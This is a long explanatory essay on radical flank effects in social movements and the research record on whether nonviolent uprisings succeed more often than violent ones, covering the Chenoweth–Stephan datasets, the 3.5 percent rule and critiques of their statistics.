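# Radical flank effects and the strategic record of violent and nonviolent movements

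## What is a radical flank, and how could it help or harm a movement?

Radical flank effects are the ways that more extreme groups in a social movement help or harm the moderates campaigning for the same cause. Researchers have looked for these effects in uprisings against governments, the American civil rights movement, climate protest and the conflict over abortion. People who campaign about the dangers of artificial intelligence now also face the question of whether radicals help or harm moderates.

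The American women's movement of the late 1960s illustrates how a radical flank could help or harm a movement. Betty Friedan and others founded the National Organization for Women (NOW) in 1966, dissatisfied that little had come of official commissions' recommendations. A younger branch grew up separately, and CWLU Herstory's *The Women's Liberation Movement*, an essay from an archive of the Chicago Women's Liberation Union, describes the two as almost distinct movements with different origins, styles and values. NOW's founders had learned politics in organisations with by-laws and elected officers, as Freeman (1978) recalls, while the younger women took their participatory style from the student New Left. Some groups, including lesbian and socialist feminists, pushed for more than NOW would. They may have made NOW look reasonable by comparison, or given opponents a way to discredit feminism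 as a whole.

A movement's radical flank is the part whose tactics or demands people see as more extreme than those of the rest. The moderate faction uses more accepted tactics or asks for less. A positive radical flank effect is a gain that the radical flank causes for the moderate faction, such as more donors or a seat at a negotiation. A negative radical flank effect is a loss that it causes for them. Both terms cover only effects on the moderates, so an effect can be positive even if the flank ruins its own reputation or the moderates fail to get the law they want.

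In 1975, the political scientist Jo Freeman applied the idea of a radical flank to feminist groups whose goals differed from those of most women's organisations, and argued that these groups strengthened the bargaining position of the National Organization for Women. The sociologist Herbert Haines made the first systematic study, in a 1984 article and a 1988 book on the civil rights movement. Morgan (1990), reviewing the book in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, writes that Haines challenged the popular belief that Black radicals had done more harm than good, and tested it by tracking organisations' outside funding. In his encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines calls a group radical to the degree that relevant audiences regard its aims, rhetoric and tactics as illegitimate. A group can therefore become moderate without changing anything it does, if its audience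 changes or a more extreme group appears.

### Radical in what sense?

Scholars have used "radical" in several senses. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and Schock (2015) distinguish three. A group may be radical in its methods. A blockade, for example, is more radical than lobbying, and an armed attack is more radical than either. A group may also be radical in how much change it seeks, from reform to revolution. Or it may be radical in its rhetoric and disposition, because it uses violent language, holds an exclusive ideology or refuses to compromise.

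A group can have radical aims without using radical methods, and vice versa. Pacifists who want to abolish private property have radical aims but mild methods, while someone who smashes windows to protest a parking rule has a modest aim but radical methods. Freeman was referring to radical goals. Most real flanks, however, are extreme in both tactics and agenda. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that this is why earlier research had not separated the influence of each.

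Chenoweth and Schock avoided the confusion by studying only violent flanks, meaning groups that use armed force alongside a mainly nonviolent campaign. They also limited their data to maximalist campaigns, which aim to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. Every campaign they studied therefore has radical aims, and the "moderates" are the people who pursue those aims without weapons. A policy campaign has a narrower aim, which is to change a law, rule or corporate practice while leaving the government in place.

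### A ladder of tactics

Most of the dispute is about methods, and these form a rough ladder:

1. Lawful protest, such as petitions, lobbying and permitted marches.
2. Disruptive tactics, which are nonviolent acts that obstruct others, such as blockades and sit-ins.
3. Property destruction, where the target is an object and nobody attacks a person.
4. Unarmed violence, which covers rioting, stone-throwing and similar acts by people without firearms or military organisation.
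5. Armed violence, from single attacks to organised insurgency.

Civil resistance is among the less radical methods. It is organised, unarmed action outside normal politics that does not physically threaten people, such as strikes, boycotts and mass protest.

Researchers differ on which tactics make a group radical. Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024) classify civil disobedience as radical in *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*. Simpson and colleagues, in an experiment on animal rights, described a radical group that blocked traffic, fouled delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence, combining tactics of different severity in one description. In the experiment reported in *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024), the violent flank physically harassed passers-by and injured a security guard. Chenoweth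 and Schock used a much stricter threshold, counting a flank that arose inside a movement only if it was armed and had killed at least one person on the other side.

Property destruction is the hardest kind of action to classify. Chenoweth and Schock define violence as harm or threat to people, so wrecking an unattended machine would not count. Kadivar and Ketchley (2018), in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, include damage to objects in their category of unarmed collective violence. They also found an inconsistency in Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's well-known comparison of violent and nonviolent uprisings, which is based on the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes datasets (NAVCO). In the case studies, violence included sabotage and the stone-throwing of the first Palestinian intifada, but in the statistics it meant armed insurgency, mostly identified by a minimum of a thousand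 battle deaths. An uprising with many riots could therefore be counted as nonviolent.

A study of guerrilla armies may find that violence hurts a movement while a study of street riots may find that it helps, and both may be right because they examine different kinds of violence. Chenoweth (2023), in *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, distinguishes unarmed collective violence, fringe violence and organised armed action, and asks researchers to be more precise.

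### How a flank could help

The simplest mechanism is the contrast effect, in which moderates look more reasonable when compared with radicals. Simpson and colleagues expect people, who like to think of themselves as reasonable, to identify with the moderates and therefore support them. Moderates can also sharpen the contrast on purpose. In *Are You One of Those Women?*, McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015) trace how conflict inside the Texas women's movement helped activists seeking an equal legal rights amendment, as one group distanced itself from another.

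Bargaining leverage can work without any change in public opinion. Radicals create a crisis that the opponent wants to end, and a deal with the moderates is the least painful way to end it. Freeman saw value in having one group apply pressure and another conciliate, with neither having to answer for the other. But an opponent who doubts that a deal will end the crisis has less reason to make one.

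Radical acts also attract attention, which can make people aware of a grievance that had been ignored. Chenoweth and Schock list a related process in which an oppositional culture spreads from violent to nonviolent activists and makes the nonviolent ones easier to mobilise.

Some radical flanks may physically protect protesters by deterring attackers or keeping the police occupied. Kadivar and Ketchley describe the latter in the 2011 Egyptian revolution, when local residents attacked police stations, disrupting the security forces and drawing them away from peaceful demonstrations.

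### How a flank could do harm

In the assimilation effect, the opposite of the contrast effect, the public judges moderates by what the radicals do, as in guilt by association. Opponents have good reason to encourage this. Counter-movement leaders can keep linking the moderates to their most extreme allies, and governments may call a peaceful movement terrorist or send in provocateurs to start violence.

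A radical flank may also reduce participation in a movement by making marches more dangerous, even for people who have no part in the violence. Ryckman argues in *A Turn to Violence*, drawing on Chenoweth and Stephan, that nonviolent campaigns attract large and varied crowds because people can join for an afternoon without training, secrecy, physical fitness or any willingness to hurt someone.

Violence can make repression look justified. Repression can backfire, meaning that the government loses support and the movement grows stronger, but this depends on the public seeing the victims as harmless. Troops who fire on an unarmed crowd may cause outrage. If gunmen are nearby, the government can present the same shooting as self-defence, and it may crack down on moderates as well as radicals.

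Finally, a radical flank may drive away allies such as donors, foreign governments and sympathetic voters. In a maximalist campaign, some of the most important potential allies work for the regime. The movement hopes for a loyalty shift, in which the opponent's soldiers, officials or other supporters stop cooperating with it, but soldiers have less reason to change sides if they fear for their lives. Freeman valued pressure from radicals but warned against "vanguardism", or acting on ultimate ideals without regard to circumstances. She gave the example of the Weather Underground, an American militant group, and complained that people who behave this way often alienate potential supporters.

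Several of these processes can happen at once. Chenoweth and Schock imagine a flank that shields activists from the police but also shrinks the crowd, so the two effects cancel out. Armed groups might also greatly help a movement in one country and greatly harm one in another. Chenoweth and Schock's statistics show an average effect of roughly zero, which could hide large effects in both directions.

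### What counts as success?

A study may measure attention, funds, opinion of the group, opinion of the policy, votes, changes in the law or regime change. In an invented town, a residents' association petitions the council to close a waste incinerator. One night, a smaller group with the same aim breaks the windows of the operator's office. The figures below, also invented, compare the month before the vandalism with the month after.

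| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| News stories about the incinerator | 4 | 40 |
| Donations to the residents' association | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Residents who approve of the association | 50% | 56% |
| Residents who approve of the smaller group | 30% | 12% |
| Residents who want the incinerator closed | 54% | 49% |
| Voters who back candidates favouring closure | 52% | 47% |
| Council votes to close it | No | No |

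A researcher who looked at donations or polled residents about the association would report a positive radical flank effect, while one who studied the election would report a negative one. Both findings can be correct, because a resident can think better of the association but worse of closing the plant.

Dasch and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement in the literature to this variety of outcomes. They measured whether people intended to join protests, donate or share posts. Chenoweth and Schock, by contrast, counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved its stated objectives within a year of its peak and had a discernible influence on the result. They criticise earlier research, including Haines's, for treating funding and attention as final results. Those are process goals, which help a movement only if they eventually lead to something else. The criticism seems right, at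 least for anyone whose aim is a law or a new government.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Even when researchers agree on a movement's outcome, they cannot assume that violence preceded failure, because groups may turn violent because they are losing. Thomas and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of nine experiments, with 1,663 participants, on causes that included immigration, abortion and marriage equality. The experimenters told people that their movement had succeeded or failed, and asked them to imagine having used conventional or radical tactics. Being told that the movement had failed made people more likely to endorse radical tactics and more likely to stop identifying with the movement. However, people who endorse a tactic in an imagined situation may not use it in a real one.

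Ryckman studied campaigns between 1945 and 2006. Nearly a fifth of the nonviolent ones in the NAVCO dataset at some point made violence their main tactic. Ryckman estimates that a campaign had an 18.4 percent chance of making this switch in the following year if it had a violent wing or its own militia and had won no concessions. The chance was 0.06 percent if it had no such group and had achieved its goals. One reason may be that moderates tend to drop out first when a movement stalls, which leaves the more radical members in charge. But lack of progress did not predict the creation of new violent groups, so failure may better explain why existing violent flanks take over than why they form.

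The opposite sequence is possible too. Simpson and colleagues suggest that a flank may adopt radical tactics as a last resort when a moderate faction is gaining public support. In *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence*, Bueno de Mesquita (2005) uses a formal model of an armed movement to argue that concessions can also leave extremists in control. The movement's moderates, who are also fighters, accept the government's offer and lay down their weapons, leaving a more violent faction. The Basque separatist group ETA killed 73 people between 1968 and 1977. Spain granted the Basque Country partial autonomy in 1978, and ETA's attacks killed 235 people from 1978 to 1980. An observer who knew only that autonomy and heavy violence had coincided might conclude that the violence won the autonomy.

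If losing makes groups violent, radical flanks will cluster in failing movements and look more harmful than they are. They will instead look more helpful than they are if the success of moderates provokes radicals, because flanks will then appear beside successful movements.

Chenoweth and Schock concede that low turnout might produce violent flanks rather than the reverse. For their case studies, they therefore chose campaigns in which the armed group either existed beforehand or emerged when participation was at its peak, which partly addresses the problem. Experiments address it better because they randomly assign who reads about a radical group. However, Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their participants read about both factions within minutes, which may favour contrast over assimilation. A questionnaire also cannot reproduce a police crackdown or the months of bargaining that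 follow a riot.

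## Do nonviolent uprisings succeed twice as often as violent ones?

In the best-known count, nonviolent uprisings succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth expanded the argument in a 2011 book of the same name. Chenoweth's later counts give almost the same ratio, although both kinds of uprising have done much worse since 2010. It is harder to show that nonviolence caused the gap, and Stephan and Chenoweth's tables support only parts of their explanation.

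Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who had studied terrorism, began the project as a sceptic. In 2006 Chenoweth attended a workshop run by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, where the readings described unarmed victories in Serbia, the Philippines and Poland. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth kept thinking of Hungary in 1956, Burma in 1988 and Tiananmen Square, where unarmed movements lost, and suspected that the victories were outliers. Maria Stephan, another participant, who by 2008 was directing the Center's educational programmes, challenged Chenoweth to design a study that would settle the question.

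### How they found and coded the campaigns

Stephan and Chenoweth defined a campaign as a series of continuous, observable actions in pursuit of a political objective. It could last days or years, but it needed recognisable leadership, which ruled out spontaneous riots. The dataset counts each campaign once, in the year it peaked. Nearly all were maximalist, though about ten had other aims, such as ending apartheid. The American civil rights movement is missing because it sought reform.

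Stephan and Chenoweth compiled their lists of nonviolent and violent campaigns from different sources. They found the nonviolent campaigns in the literature on nonviolent conflict and social movements, checked them against encyclopedias, case studies and a specialist bibliography, and then asked experts to point out misjudged or missing cases. For the violent campaigns, they relied mainly on existing lists of wars and counterinsurgency operations, above all the Correlates of War database, which includes only wars with at least a thousand battle deaths.

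Datasets of uprisings include a war if it killed enough people, whether or not the rebels won, but they include an unarmed movement only if somebody thought it worth writing about. Scholars can easily overlook a movement that the police crushed in its first week. Stephan and Chenoweth conceded in a footnote that their data might overrepresent successful nonviolent movements for this reason, and called it the study's major limitation. Consulting experts can add only the failed movements that those experts have heard of.

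Many struggles were hard to label as violent or nonviolent. Armed and unarmed groups often fought the same government at the same time, and South Africa's African National Congress used both methods over its history. Stephan and Chenoweth classified each campaign by its main method and counted it as violent if it involved a significant amount of violence.

The 2008 article counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated objective within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. In the opening chapter of their book, *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) set a tighter limit of one year from the campaign's peak. They did not count the Greek resistance to Nazi occupation as a full success, because the Germans withdrew mainly for other reasons. They counted India's independence movement as only a partial success, because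 the British took more than a year to leave. Partial or "limited" success meant significant concessions, such as local autonomy for a movement that had wanted independence.

Stephan and Chenoweth counted campaigns that were still going in 2006 as failures, including West Papua's resistance to Indonesia, which began in 1964. This rule could have unfairly lowered the success rate of violent campaigns if insurgencies last longer than strikes and marches. But Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, used a larger dataset and calculated success rates only for the 565 campaigns that had ended. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 51 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent, so unfinished campaigns do not explain the gap.

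Differences in aims explain little of the gap. Violent campaigns did better only at secession, where 4 of 41 succeeded and no nonviolent campaign did. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded much more often at overthrowing governments and slightly more often in campaigns over territory. Since a little over 100 of the 323 campaigns were nonviolent, excluding the violent secession campaigns would raise the violent success rate only from 26 percent to roughly 30.

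### Why nonviolence might win, and what the tables show

Chenoweth and Stephan argue that unarmed campaigns grow larger because more people can join them, and that attacks on a large unarmed crowd backfire. In their account, soldiers, officials and business owners then begin to abandon the regime, and those who remain would rather negotiate than fight people who are not trying to kill them.

Chenoweth and Stephan sort the obstacles to joining a campaign that Ryckman described into moral, physical, informational and commitment barriers, and argue that all four are lower for an unarmed campaign. The 2008 tables don't measure participation, so they can't be used to test whether more people join unarmed campaigns. Later data support the claim. In *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, Chenoweth and Shay (2022) found that far more people had taken part in nonviolent than in violent campaigns since the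 Second World War.

A large movement can interrupt more of what a government depends on. In a 2019 Harvard Gazette interview, *Nonviolent resistance proves potent weapon*, Chenoweth described how Black South Africans kept working for white businesses but stopped buying from them, after storing food and planning for Christmas presents. Several months later, the owners were demanding that the government do something. But a popular cause will attract more people and may also be more likely to win for other reasons, such as sympathy inside the government, so a movement's size could partly reflect strength that already existed.

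East Timor is Stephan and Chenoweth's main example of backfire. Indonesia invaded in 1975 and had largely destroyed the armed resistance by 1980, in a war that killed close to a third of the population. From 1988 a network of young activists organised protests, often timed for visits by foreign dignitaries. When Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people in a peaceful funeral procession in 1991, a British cameraman filmed it and the footage caused outrage abroad. The Timorese responded by taking their protests into Indonesia and seeking allies there. Almost 80 percent of voters chose independence in 1999. In the eight years between the massacre and the vote, however, an economic crisis and a mass uprising had brought down Indonesia's president. A small guerrilla force had also kept its weapons throughout. The case is consistent with backfire but cannot show how much it contributed to independence.

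The statistical evidence is weaker than a famous figure suggests. Among 234 campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, Stephan and Chenoweth estimated that nonviolent ones were more than six times likelier to succeed. Their figure, 6.39, is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two groups, after adjusting for factors such as how democratic the government was and how long the campaign lasted. Odds ratios like this are typically much higher than ratios of success rates. In Chenoweth's 2020 count, nonviolent campaigns had about 1.5 successes for every failure and violent ones about 0.4, which gives an odds ratio of 3.6, although the nonviolent success rate was only about twice as high.

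The figure compares nonviolent with violent campaigns when both face repression. If repression backfires, a nonviolent campaign should also do better when the regime attacks it than when the regime holds back. Stephan and Chenoweth tested this by analysing each type separately, and found that regime violence had no significant effect on the outcome of either. On this evidence, repression does not explain why nonviolent campaigns succeeded more often. But the test was weak, because 234 of the 267 campaigns appear to have faced regime violence, leaving only about 33 for comparison.

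Security forces sometimes turn against a government during a nonviolent uprising. In Serbia in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on demonstrators, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. In the Philippines in 1986, part of the army turned against President Ferdinand Marcos after a disputed election, and unarmed civilians, including nuns and priests, surrounded the rebels' barracks to protect them from troops still loyal to him. Marcos left for Hawaii. Communist guerrillas had been fighting his government for years without taking power.

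Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent methods to make such defections more common across the whole dataset, but they found no significant effect. Their estimate puts the odds of defection about 50 percent higher in nonviolent campaigns, with an uncertainty range from slightly lower to more than double. They reported that defections occurred in 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of successful violent ones. That comparison leaves out failed campaigns, so it cannot show which method produces more defections.

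A nonviolent campaign's odds of success were 46 times higher when security forces defected on a large scale, while violent campaigns gained no significant benefit. An estimate that large from only 94 nonviolent campaigns cannot be precise. It is also uncertain whether the defections caused the success, because Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections up to a campaign's end, and soldiers may desert a government they already expect to fall.

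They suggested that their measure was too narrow because it left out civil servants and other civilians. That seems plausible. In the economist Paul Krugman's interview *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (2025), Chenoweth gave the example of South Korea, where the president declared martial law in the middle of the night. Trade unions called people to parliament and by morning could credibly threaten a general strike. In Chenoweth's account, this persuaded the generals and others around the president that the plan would not work. A dataset that recorded only mutinies might leave out the unions' role.

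**Bargaining.** Members of a regime have less to fear from a deal with people who have not been killing their colleagues. Among campaigns that faced repression, nonviolent ones had about twelve times the odds of violent ones of winning limited concessions rather than failing outright. This fits the theory, but Stephan and Chenoweth had no direct measure of willingness to negotiate, and governments may have found the nonviolent campaigns' demands easier to meet.

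The findings on foreign help offer some indirect support for the emphasis on participation. Open backing from another state nearly tripled a violent campaign's odds of success but did not help nonviolent ones. International sanctions against the regime showed a similar pattern, though both effects for violent campaigns were only marginally significant. Stephan and Chenoweth reason that armed groups need outside help because they have fewer members, while an unarmed movement that receives foreign money may neglect its supporters at home.

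Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that their design could not establish cause because it did not track the order of events. The book's more elaborate regressions are now also disputed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein 2026) reported errors and fragile results, and Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum with 13 pages of corrected tables in April 2026.

### The 3.5 percent rule

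The most widely repeated number from this research comes from the "3.5 percent rule", the claim that no government has survived once 3.5 percent of its people took part in a campaign's peak event. In the United States, that would be nearly 12 million people. The number does not appear in the book. Chenoweth presented it in a 2013 talk, building on a suggestion by the political scientist Mark Lichbach that 5 percent of a population could bring down a government. In the 2019 interview, Harvard Gazette quoted Chenoweth as saying that a 3.5 percent share "guarantees a successful campaign".

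The 3.5 percent figure refers to the share of a country's population visible at a single event, usually the largest demonstration, and excludes others who took part during the campaign or sympathised with it. A movement that can bring out that many people in one day probably has far more supporters at home.

Few campaigns have reached the threshold. Successful ones include Czechoslovakia's Velvet Revolution of 1989, Georgia's Rose Revolution of 2003 and Lebanon's Cedar Revolution of 2005. A perfect record over so few cases is weak evidence for a law. Even if the true failure rate at the threshold were one in four, a group of ten campaigns would all succeed about 6 percent of the time.

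The 3.5 percent rule did not hold in Bahrain or Brunei. Chenoweth (2020), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, reported that the Bahraini uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6 percent of the population had joined at its peak. Both countries are small monarchies with powerful foreign protectors, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain. Chenoweth now calls the rule "a tendency, rather than a law", and adds that most successful nonviolent movements won without reaching 3.5 percent.

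Chenoweth also warned that organisation, momentum and strategic leadership may matter as much as numbers and often precede them. The movements in the data did not know about the rule, and they grew through months or years of organising, mostly before social media. A group that tries to reach 3.5 percent through online publicity might fill the streets without building the strength that large crowds used to indicate. Commons Library, an online collection for activists, quotes Chenoweth as saying that "no one knows whether the rule will hold" once people aim for it.

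A government's weakness may also draw larger crowds. Chenoweth told Krugman that the East European revolutions of 1989 gathered speed once people could see from their windows that the government was weak. Hundreds of thousands came out, and within days some regimes had fallen. The crowds surely hastened the collapse, but many people joined because it already looked possible. If this is common, huge crowds will tend to form when governments are already close to collapse, and an equally large crowd might achieve much less against a secure government.

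More recent work casts doubt on a fixed threshold for participation. According to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking found that movements that target particular supporters of a regime can set off a cascade of defections with very few participants.

### Falling success since 2010

Chenoweth's 2020 essay extended the count to 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019, of which 325 were mainly nonviolent and 303 involved organised armed resistance. The overall results barely changed, but the results for the last decade were very different from those for earlier decades.

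| Outcome | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success, all campaigns that had ended | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |
| Success since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65 percent of the time in the 1990s, but only about one in three has fully succeeded since 2010. The success rate of violent campaigns fell by a larger proportion, so nonviolent campaigns went from being twice as likely to succeed as violent ones to about four times as likely. The gap in percentage points hardly changed.

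Chenoweth considered three explanations that lay outside the movements. Some regimes may have become more entrenched. Governments may have learned from past uprisings, for example by infiltrating movements and provoking them into violence. The United States may have stopped pressing its allies to respect human rights. Chenoweth thought these explanations incomplete, because observers tend to call a regime unshakeable until it falls and weak afterwards, as they did with Sudan's in 2019, and because American support for democracy had always been selective.

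The essay instead put most of the blame on changes in the movements:

- Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent since 2010.
- Organisers relied too heavily on street demonstrations, which are quicker to arrange than general strikes but cost the government less.
- Social media helped them to gather a crowd at short notice but not to build organisations that could plan or negotiate, and it made surveillance easier.
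- More than half of nonviolent movements had a violent flank, up from 30 to 35 percent between the 1970s and 2010.

All four trends occurred in the same years, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. They also don't explain why armed rebels did worse. An overreliance on marches, for example, cannot explain guerrilla defeats. Chenoweth mentions one cause specific to armed rebels, the loss of weapons and money from the superpowers after the Cold War, but their success rate had already been falling since the 1970s. Because both methods have become less effective, it is reasonable to suspect that governments have become better at defeating opponents of every kind.

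By 2025 Chenoweth was giving more weight to what governments do. In the interview with Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth stressed that defections had become rarer, especially among security forces. Rulers now train soldiers to resist the sympathy that stopped the Serbian police from shooting, purge officers whose loyalty they doubt, and bring in outsiders who have no relatives among the protesters. They also share intelligence and money with one another. Chenoweth advises movements to concentrate on other supporters of the regime, such as business owners, who may be easier to win over. These points will be part of a book with the working title "The End of People Power".

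Better record-keeping could account for some of the decline. Chenoweth counted 96 new nonviolent campaigns between 2010 and 2019, against 60 in the decade before, and noted that the internet makes it easier to learn about events that once went unreported. If researchers now notice small movements that fail quickly, both average participation and the success rate will fall even if nonviolent resistance works as well as ever. Chenoweth at first wondered whether the decline was a statistical effect, but rejected the idea because armed campaigns were also failing more often, even as they became rarer. That is reasonable evidence against the suggestion that the success rate fell merely because nonviolence became more common, but it does not rule out a change in which unarmed movements researchers notice.

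Newer versions of the data have not reversed the trend. Chenoweth and Shay date the decline in nonviolent success to 2001. In a 2022 article on protest after the pandemic, Chenoweth reported that maximalist nonviolent campaigns were seeing their lowest success rates in more than a century. According to Harvard's Ash Center, the latest version of NAVCO covers 627 mass mobilisations from 1900 to 2021, but none from the past five years. Chenoweth's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that movements demanding democracy have done worse, losing in about 90 percent of cases since 2010. The 34 percent figure covers a broader group that also includes campaigns to expel an occupier or secede.

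## How well does the two-to-one finding stand up to criticism?

Nonviolent uprisings still succeed more often than armed ones after most of the corrections critics have proposed, although some corrections narrow the gap. The evidence that nonviolence caused the gap is much weaker, because movements with broad support tend to choose nonviolent methods and might have done well whatever they chose.

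### Failures that nobody recorded

Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that some nonviolent failures are missing from their data, and these could make a large difference to the comparison. Chenoweth and Schock count 106 of the 323 campaigns as nonviolent, and a 53 percent success rate means that about 56 of them succeeded. About 56 of the 217 violent campaigns also succeeded, or 26 percent. The difference in success rates therefore comes entirely from the number of campaigns that fell short, about 50 nonviolent and 161 violent, and failures are what researchers find hardest to count.

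Adding unrecorded failures lowers the nonviolent success rate as follows:

| Unrecorded nonviolent failures | Nonviolent success rate | Ratio to the violent rate of 26% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 53% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 44% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 36% | 1.4 |
| 110 | 26% | 1.0 |

The success rates would be equal only if the researchers had missed about 110 failed nonviolent campaigns, more than two-thirds of all such failures. If they had missed half, nonviolent campaigns would still have succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones.

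The dataset probably omits some nonviolent cases, because none of its main sources for them aimed to be complete. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, points out that one source covered transitions from autocracy to democracy, and so mostly successes. Another was a bibliography of major examples that used only English-language material available in British libraries.

The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq looked for South American campaigns that the dataset had missed. According to Dworschak, Lehoucq found 13, of which 11 were nonviolent, and only three of those 11 had succeeded. Chenoweth replied in 2016 that the first version of the dataset had missed some cases, but that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for including them. Adding all 11 would lower the nonviolent success rate only from 53 to 50 percent. If 110 campaigns were missing and three in every 11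 had succeeded, as in Lehoucq's cases, the rate would fall to about 40 percent, compared with 26 percent if all 110 had failed.

Violent failures are missing too. Most violent cases had to reach a thousand battle deaths to be included, which leaves out rebels whom the police rounded up in the first month. For each missing violent failure, one more missing nonviolent failure is needed to close the gap. Many violent failures may be missing, because small armed groups seldom win. Stephan and Chenoweth cite research by Max Abrahms, who found that terrorist groups achieved their policy objectives only 7 percent of the time. But a minimum number of deaths also excludes rebels who won quickly with little fighting. The political scientist Alexei Anisin complains that the data omit many successful violent revolutions as well as failed nonviolent ones.

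Dahl, Gates and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for numbers*, checked whether small nonviolent movements are left out of the lists of civil wars and nonviolent campaigns more often than small violent ones. They used databases of terrorist attacks and civil unrest that also record minor events to count the years in which each country had attacks or unrest. Years with violent attacks were about 2.3 times as common outside civil wars as during them. Years with unrest were 2.1 times as common outside the recorded nonviolent campaigns as during them. By this measure, the lists omit low-level violence at least as often as low-level protest. But the test is rough, because a year with one riot or one bombing is very different from a failed attempt to overthrow a government.

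Later versions of the data give some further reassurance. Chenoweth's 2020 list had about three times as many nonviolent campaigns as the original. At least 60 of the additions must have begun before 2000, even if every campaign since then was new to the list. If most of these older campaigns had failed, the success rate should have dropped well below half. Instead it stayed just above half, although the later figure leaves out unfinished campaigns. Chenoweth and Stephan (2016) reported in the Washington Post that 51 percent of nonviolent campaigns and 27 percent of violent ones had succeeded in a count up to 2015.

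Failed unarmed movements missing from the data have probably inflated the gap somewhat. They are unlikely to explain most of it, unless there were many more of them than Lehoucq's search or the later lists suggest.

### How fragile are the regressions?

Chenoweth and Stephan's book uses regressions to compare campaigns while adjusting for factors such as the country's population and the power of the state. Dworschak found that nonviolence had no statistically significant effect in three of the eight main regressions. Chenoweth and Stephan had marked all three results as highly significant in their table because they tested nonviolence and the number of participants together.

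Dworschak then asked how many missing failures would overturn the result of the most detailed regression that did show a significant effect. That regression covered only 134 campaigns because the others lacked some of the necessary data. Dworschak estimated the missing values for the failed nonviolent campaigns it had left out and added those campaigns back at random, repeating this 10,000 times. Adding one campaign was usually enough to make the effect statistically insignificant.

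Dworschak's test is less damaging than it sounds because the result was barely significant to begin with. Its p-value was about 0.07, meaning that a difference this large would appear about 7 percent of the time if the method made no difference. Among the 134 campaigns, 58 percent of the nonviolent ones and 27 percent of the violent ones succeeded. One more nonviolent failure would lower the 58 percent to 57. The test shows that the regression cannot rule out chance, but it does not show that the gap is small.

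The regression also compared campaigns with similar numbers of participants. If nonviolence works mainly by attracting large crowds, as Chenoweth and Stephan believe, then holding crowd size constant removes much of the effect they wanted to measure. Dworschak reran the analysis without this adjustment. The effect grew, and overturning it now took more than 7 missing failures in one version and more than 17 in another.

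The same reanalysis suggests how much of the nonviolent advantage depends on participation. Nonviolent campaigns were 34 percentage points more likely to succeed than violent ones without an adjustment for crowd size, and 20 points more likely with one. When Dworschak also adjusted for continent and decade, the advantage was 26 points without the crowd-size adjustment and 12 points with it.

Dworschak concludes that the book does not provide robust statistical evidence that nonviolence works better, but stresses that this is not evidence that violence works better. Crabtree and Holbein's 2026 report of errors in the book is another reason not to rely on its regressions. The simple success rates do not depend on the regressions, but they cannot by themselves show whether nonviolence draws large crowds or whether movements that could draw large crowds with or without violence choose nonviolence.

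### Do stronger movements choose nonviolence?

Comparing success rates could overstate the effect of nonviolence if movements that can draw large crowds are more likely to choose it. For example, one movement might want to remove a hated dictator and be able to bring 500,000 people into the capital or recruit 5,000 fighters. Another might speak for a small minority in a border region and be able to gather 5,000 marchers, whom the government would ignore, or 500 fighters, who could make the region hard to govern. If the first movement marches and wins while the second fights and loses, nonviolence would appear to explain the difference, but the second might also have lost if it had marched.

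Dahl and colleagues built a formal model of this choice. They assume that a given number of people can achieve more with weapons than without them, but that more people will join an unarmed movement. Let *a* be the size of the audience that might support a movement, m_n(*a*) the number who would join a nonviolent campaign and m_v(*a*) the number who would join a violent one. If π_n and π_v are the chances of winning with those numbers, the movement chooses nonviolence when

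π_n(m_n(*a*)) > π_v(m_v(*a*)).

A nonviolent movement's larger crowd more than makes up for its lack of weapons once the number of participants passes some critical point. Smaller movements have a better chance of success with violence, though that chance may still be poor.

The data fit this account. In the conflicts that Dahl and colleagues examined, the median nonviolent campaign had 100,000 participants and the median rebel force had 4,000. Most nonviolent campaigns took place in the capital or across the whole country, while most armed conflicts stayed in outlying areas. The median urban population was 16.5 million in countries with nonviolent campaigns and 5.2 million in countries with civil wars.

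The difference in participation is ambiguous evidence because participants were counted after each movement had chosen its method. A ratio of 25 to one could mean that nonviolence attracts people or that popular movements choose it. Facts from before the choice are more informative. Dahl and colleagues found that larger ethnic groups seeking self-determination were more likely to use either method, but that the likelihood of nonviolent action rose much faster with size. This suggests that potential support influences the choice.

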